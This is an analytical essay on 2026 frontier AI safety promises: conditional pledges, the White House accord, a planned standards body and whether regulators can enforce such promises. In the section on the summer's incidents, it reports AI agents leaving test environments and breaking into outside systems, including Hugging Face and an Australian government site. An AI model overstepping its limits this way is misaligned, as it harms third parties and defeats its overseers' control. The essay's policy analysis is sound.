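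The rewrite can be read as a more honest signal. If Anthropic would not have stopped while reckless competitors went ahead, its old promise was misleading, and rivals who doubted it learned nothing from it. From the new promise, rivals can learn what would persuade Anthropic to hold back, which a company in a stag hunt needs to know. The new promise also gives them a reason to produce evidence of safety that others can check, since Anthropic isn't bound without it.

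But the same clauses could lead everyone towards the level of the least careful company. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 8, 8 and 3. Under OpenAI's clause, the first could weaken its safeguards to just above 3 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Under Anthropic's clause, the second would have no duty to match the first, because the third had failed to show that its models were safe. One careless company is therefore enough to permit a reduction and to remove the duty to match stronger safeguards. If Anthropic had three close rivals, each independently 80% likely to meet the condition in its clause, all three would meet it only about half the time.

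The timing also raises suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Anthropic had already published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so the timing doesn't prove evasion. But if its pledge to hold back had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that condition into the pledge in 2023. When a company withdraws an unconditional promise as difficult cases approach, others have some reason to discount its conditional promises.

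Anthropic's visible protections didn't fall in the months after the rewrite, and METR published outside reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reporting. This supports the more charitable reading only weakly, because the dropped pledge concerned more dangerous models than the ones these protections cover. The rewritten text works as an honest conditional offer if all the companies involved publish good evidence of safety. In a close race with even one company that doesn't, it lets the laxest company set the standard. The poor grades outside the top three suggest that such a race is the more realistic case, at least if one of the lower-graded companies catches up.

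Both clauses also depend on information the companies may not have. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival is careless, and Anthropic needs "strong evidence" that its rivals are careful. Yet OpenAI has complained that it doesn't know what standards its rivals follow. Until someone can check what rivals do, both companies may lack the evidence to apply their clauses, in which case Anthropic's ordinary plan applies.

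### Why the policies look alike

Developers' frameworks could resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with signalling. There is direct evidence that companies imitated each other. OpenAI notes in its framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy influenced its criteria for which risks to track. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers readers to documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic said in 2024 that it hoped others would draw on its policy.

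Published signals do spread, but their format spread most easily. Anthropic introduced its two types of report in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted them six months later. By February 2026, Anthropic had replaced them with a single risk report. When companies copy one another's documents without agreeing to keep them aligned, they can adopt a format that their rivals are about to abandon.

The companies also had the same adviser, METR, which came up with the idea of such policies, has written example frameworks and offers to help developers draft their own. It has tested models in partnership with both OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Some of the common elements that METR found may therefore be METR's own ideas. The agreement can still be just as useful, because an adviser trusted by several rivals can make a neutral first proposal. But the similarity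 is weaker evidence that the companies reached the same view independently, or that they would have converged by reading each other's announcements.

People have also carried ideas between the companies. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters. One test would be to check whether policies become more alike soon after senior safety staff change employers. Staff who move may also know how a former employer tests its models in practice, which they couldn't learn from a published policy.

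The first three frameworks, published between September 2023 and May 2024, already had much the same structure. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research as its risk areas, all of which OpenAI had covered five months earlier. Law can't explain this early similarity, because the EU's code of practice didn't appear until July 2025, and California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 that September. Legislators seem to have borrowed the structure from the companies. The Californian law requires large developers to describe their thresholds, and the European code calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

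Law has become more important since then, though developers address it partly in separate documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. The legal documents will probably become more alike because they cover the same questions, while the voluntary ones can still diverge.

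The new laws will also make it harder to judge what voluntary signals achieve. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so later counts of published policies will partly measure legal compliance. METR's December 2025 count of twelve out of twenty is close to the last that mainly reflects what companies chose to do.

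## The public signals of 2026 and what followed them

A company's safety framework lets rivals see what it plans to do with its own models. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies also began to say publicly how they would respond to one another. We can see what each speaker and their rivals did in the months that followed.

### Offers to slow down if others did

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, told an interviewer that he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Amodei said there that he would prefer slower progress, but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would mainly be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

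One would expect statements like these from companies in a stag hunt. But a sincere offer may lead to nothing if it depends on every other company. Amodei's version was more useful in this respect because it depended mainly on one named rival, though it also relied on an export policy that neither man controlled. Neither offer defined slowing down or included a way to check it, so nobody could say that either company broke a promise when both went on releasing more capable models.

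### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Hassabis was much more specific on 14 July, when he proposed a body to examine the most advanced models before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the design. The US government would back the body and developers would pay for it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test models for deception and for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and biology. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able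 to slow the industry if necessary.

Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had praised the plan. Elon Musk's support was the most surprising, because xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and in June he had responded to the idea of an AI regulator with a joke. But he called the plan only "a good starting point for discussions", which committed xAI to nothing. Amodei liked the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft. The company heads therefore all wanted a body to oversee AI developers, but they disagreed about who should appoint it.

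TechCentral also suggests a motive that has little to do with safety. About a month earlier, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 had shown that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight. A company that feared the same treatment would benefit from an orderly procedure.

The government did its own work largely in private. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August the White House went over a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but wouldn't publish the text. Only the companies that took part could learn what officials expected of them, and outsiders had no published text to check anyone's conduct against.

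Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts that same month and stayed on as chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His later statements are therefore weaker evidence of what Google will do.

### One offer that a rival matched

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. On the 12th, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes its three-part plan. Frontier developers would give independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. With help from democratic governments, the companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian countries.

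Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Slowing or pausing AI development as a whole would be the hardest.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the replies other leaders posted the same day. Altman called the evaluators a great idea, wrote that "we will do the same", and said he would share more soon. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work, and linked to his own July proposal. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither Hassabis nor Musk promised in those posts to let evaluators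 in.

Altman matched the most concrete part of the plan, access for evaluators. Amodei had said what the access would involve, so Altman could adopt it in one sentence. Adopting "limits on the rate of progress" would have required negotiating the limits first. The promise was also easy to match because having evaluators on site doesn't in itself delay a release. And Anthropic's offer was unconditional, so there was no question of who would go first.

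The quick reply doesn't prove that Amodei changed OpenAI's plans, because Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed joint standards before the essay appeared. Amodei may have announced an understanding that was already forming in private. Announcing it was still useful, because employees, investors and other developers could see that both companies had made the same promise.

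Restraint is easier to sustain when rivals learn of breaches quickly. Evaluators inside a company can speed this up only if they are allowed to report to someone outside it. If their findings must stay confidential, the company learns about its own failings, but its rivals still have to wait for the next release to find out about them.

Some critics asked how independent the evaluators could be and who would write the standards they applied. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press, which wrote the Los Angeles Times article, that independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step until companies settled on the measures and made them public. A company that can revoke an evaluator's badge has some power over what the evaluator writes. Companies could also keep the same promise in different ways. One might let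 evaluators read its training records and publish their findings, while another might let them read finished reports and brief management.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, his company holds that each developer should be responsible for its own products' safety and that no public or private body should govern them all. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, similarly called safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves.

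### The planned Standards Authority

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The most detailed account comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting from unnamed people. The body would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
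- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The third function could make earlier signals much more useful. If three companies have each promised "adequate" testing, a body that specifies which tests count as adequate tells each company which tests to expect from the others. But the body could also end up requiring only what all three already do.

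Much of the design remained open in late September. The working group hadn't decided whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing for the federal government, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that reports hadn't described any enforcement powers. Candidates for senior posts reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes of METR was among the candidates for scientific adviser. The working group hadn't yet approached all of the candidates.

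The companies had first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, and a private one was their second choice. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public–private regulator, but the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it, according to 李. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The three companies therefore worked together partly because the government had told them to, not only because of their signals to each other.

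Meta's and Nvidia's objections may be sincere, but both companies also have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells to most of the industry, so slower development could reduce orders for its chips. Meta would have to answer to a body whose first rules came from three of its competitors.

Smaller developers have a similar complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argued in reply to Amodei's essay that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the standards, and the limits on progress, for everyone. He also objected to giving them an antitrust waiver. Others worried that the authority would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers, who might have little say in the rules.

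Most small companies wouldn't have to take part. Hassabis's proposal exempts start-ups and academic systems, and the authority's planners don't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Exemptions reduce the cost to small companies today, but they don't address Gomez's objection about who writes the rules. A start-up that succeeds will one day cross the frontier threshold and have to follow standards that its largest competitors designed. A board with an independent majority, as Hassabis proposed, would address the objection better, if the three companies adopt it. Gomez doesn't seem to oppose common standards themselves, because Cohere signed the Paris call in November and so promised to develop and follow common technical standards.

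Leaving developers out also weakens the standard. If Meta or an open-source developer released a comparable model without the tests, the companies following the standard would bear the cost of tests that a direct competitor had skipped, and each would have a reason to relax its own testing.

By 4 December 2026 there was no confirmed launch. The organisers had hoped to launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, so they weren't yet late, though Hassabis had wanted a working body before the year ended. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which began with similar aims, doubted that the new organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another institution.

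### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on frontier models. Under it, companies that train and deploy these models should have four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine reported:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into other systems.
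2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" are the same document, though some writers treat them as separate. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the first name as the title of the signed document and quotes its four layers at length. The passages match those in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which shows the White House posting the text under the second name. The date and signatories also match.

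The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. The signatories wrote that each company "should" have the controls and that their companies "are committed to doing this". Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

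The accord is also further from a shared standard than it looks, because the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are meant to do. A developer whose weak controls worked as designed could pass, and could do better than one whose much stricter controls sometimes failed. The chemical industry's outside audits had the same weakness.

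This may be why Zuckerberg could sign. The accord begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which had been Meta's argument against coordination. He called the accord "a significant positive step". The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the accord itself contains no common rules. Supporters and opponents of a common standard could agree on it because it didn't settle their dispute.

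On 3 December the six signatories, with SpaceX representing Musk's AI business, met administration officials and set dates (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
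| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

In September the companies agreed that they should have auditors, and nine weeks later they agreed on when to hire them, so an outsider can check in January whether six companies have each named an auditor. This is some evidence that repeating a promise can improve it. But the minimum standards are still internal, so each company could meet its deadline with different standards.

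Repetition didn't always make promises more precise. The day after the White House meeting, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the ten principles after about two months of negotiation. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but nobody could check in January whether a company had done so.

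### Whether a regulator could enforce a public promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even if it sets no penalty. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Commentators on the White House commitments of 2023 argued that developers could be liable under this rule if they broke public safety promises.

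The FTC has often used the law this way in privacy cases. In 2014 Snapchat settled charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating that settlement.

The argument is strongest when a company makes a false statement about the present. If a developer announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had, the FTC would have a straightforward case. Its case would be much weaker against a company that said it would "aim" to convene a committee and then didn't. Commitments that use words like "should" and "adequate" cause similar difficulty.

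The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, who may not care much about a safeguard that protects strangers from a biological attack. According to The Free Press Journal, the companies said the four layers would give both customers and the public confidence in how the technology operates. That makes the FTC's task a little easier, because the companies would find it awkward to argue later that no customer relied on the promise.

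Even a successful case might do little at first, because a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with large fines if the company breaks that order. The FTC also decides which cases to bring and may hesitate to punish companies over an accord that the president wants them to enforce themselves. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and are more independent. Securities law also prohibits misleading investors about matters important to them, which gives a listed company such as Meta another reason to be careful.

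The threat of enforcement could make companies more honest, but it could also make them vaguer. A company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit over "we will give evaluators access to every training run" may publish "we support meaningful external evaluation" instead. Rivals would learn less from the vaguer statement, and the FTC would find it harder to enforce.

### What companies signed and what they did

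| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator offer of 12 September | Made it | Promised to match it | General support from Hassabis | Rejected industry-wide coordination |
| Planned Standards Authority | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser | Probably outside the first round |
| White House accord | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris call | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

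All four companies signed the accord, which lets each keep its own rules. Only two signed the Paris call, whose backers promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, as BetaKit reported. The US government's role may partly explain the difference, since it hosted the accord and stayed out of the Paris call. Still, the companies that promised the most in September also promised the most in November.

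Anthropic and OpenAI also sacrificed the most. According to Stan, Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. OpenAI had already paused some of its training and adopted its costly new monitoring, and Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November. Neither company made these steps conditional on a rival doing the same. Anthropic's competitors had only a few days to respond before the December meetings, so it is too early to say whether any will follow.

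The promise about evaluators is a better test of whether companies that make the same promise then act alike. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic in 2026, but testing one model is different from having a permanent desk and an employee's access. To show it had kept the promise, each company would have to say who the evaluators were, which systems they could open, whether they could watch a model during training, and what they could publish without permission. If Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar answers, a public signal would have helped to produce similar conduct. The outside auditors the accord calls for weren't due until 31 December, and an auditor who visits to check controls wouldn't satisfy the evaluator promise either.

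### What the summer's incidents explain

Developers may have agreed in September because of incidents involving their models rather than their chief executives' statements. During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health website.

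The timing suggests that the incidents did not cause all of the signals. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hassabis had published his proposal two days earlier, and three rival chief executives had already praised it. Amodei had called for a federal agency even before that. But those proposals were mostly about what a government or a new body should do. The promises that companies could carry out themselves, including the evaluators and the four layers of control, came after the incidents.

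The wording of the accord also suggests that the incidents influenced it. Hassabis's proposal had emphasised dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The accord adds a promise that models will not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine links this promise to the disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In December the companies repeated the point when they agreed on the controls they would announce by the end of the month.

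Meta's behaviour fits this explanation too. Zuckerberg had rejected public appeals from rivals but signed after Meta had its own incident to explain, which suggests that the appeals were not the main cause. But the president had also invited him to the White House, which would be difficult to refuse whatever Meta's safety record. Google, by contrast, joined the plan for a standards body even though none of the disclosures that Infosecurity Magazine describes came from Google. With so few companies, neither case is strong evidence.

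An incident can also make signals more effective. In the earlier table on delaying a release, joint delay was worth 4 to each developer and stopped being stable if a developer that released alone got 5. Suppose that was the real payoff in the spring, and that the summer's break-ins convinced every company that rushing could reduce its payoff by 2 through lawsuits, lost customers and political trouble. Releasing alone would be worth 3, and joint delay would be stable again. A promise to delay would have been worthless in the spring, but by autumn it could reassure a company that was willing to wait but unsure about its rivals.

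The incidents seem to better explain why companies acted in the autumn, while the earlier signals seem to better explain what they agreed to. A break-in at Hugging Face doesn't by itself explain why they would settle on evaluators with company laptops or a body modelled on the brokers' regulator. People had already proposed those ideas in public, so companies could take them up when they suddenly needed to agree on something.

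### Commercial pressure and the companies outside

A company that delays alone can lose a lot of money. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year. A six-week delay postpones about $1.2 billion of that. If customers wait, the company still earns most of the money later, but if a rival releases a better model in the meantime, some customers may leave permanently. How much the company loses therefore depends on what its competitors do, even if it would delay regardless of their actions.

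Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings when their leaders called for slower development. An offering gives a company a reason to keep releasing impressive models, but also to look responsible, because investors may pay less for a company that could face lawsuits or a government shutdown. OpenAI put off its offering beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. Postponing an offering is a signal that requires more sacrifice than an essay, although a company might also do it because it expects a poor price. Altman wrote that safety measures had significant costs and that "pacing will be well worth this cost". If he is right about the cost, each company will be tempted to avoid it with every new model.

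Developers outside the agreements make that temptation stronger. Hassabis wanted his standards to apply to models from every country, but he didn't explain how a body in the United States would make Chinese companies submit theirs. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access to AI, not from technological barriers. His position doesn't depend on American restraint, so an American promise to slow down gives him no reason to do the same. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a slowdown was possible in theory but considered the international cooperation it needed "highly unrealistic".

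Governments can reach some of these outsiders by controlling who may sell in their countries. On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security requirements for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, reports that companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

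Companies had already promised most of these things somewhere, so the years of voluntary statements may have made the list easier to write. But the government published the list on the same day as the recommendations of a review into the OpenAI agent's intrusion. The government had called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that it consider mandatory deadlines for reporting when an AI system misbehaves or causes a cyber incident.

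By then, Australia had not published a draft law and had not decided which models the rules would cover or when they would start. Its market is also small enough that a developer could leave it. But if the law passes, any developer that stays would have to let an independent evaluator examine its models, even if it had refused to join any voluntary scheme.
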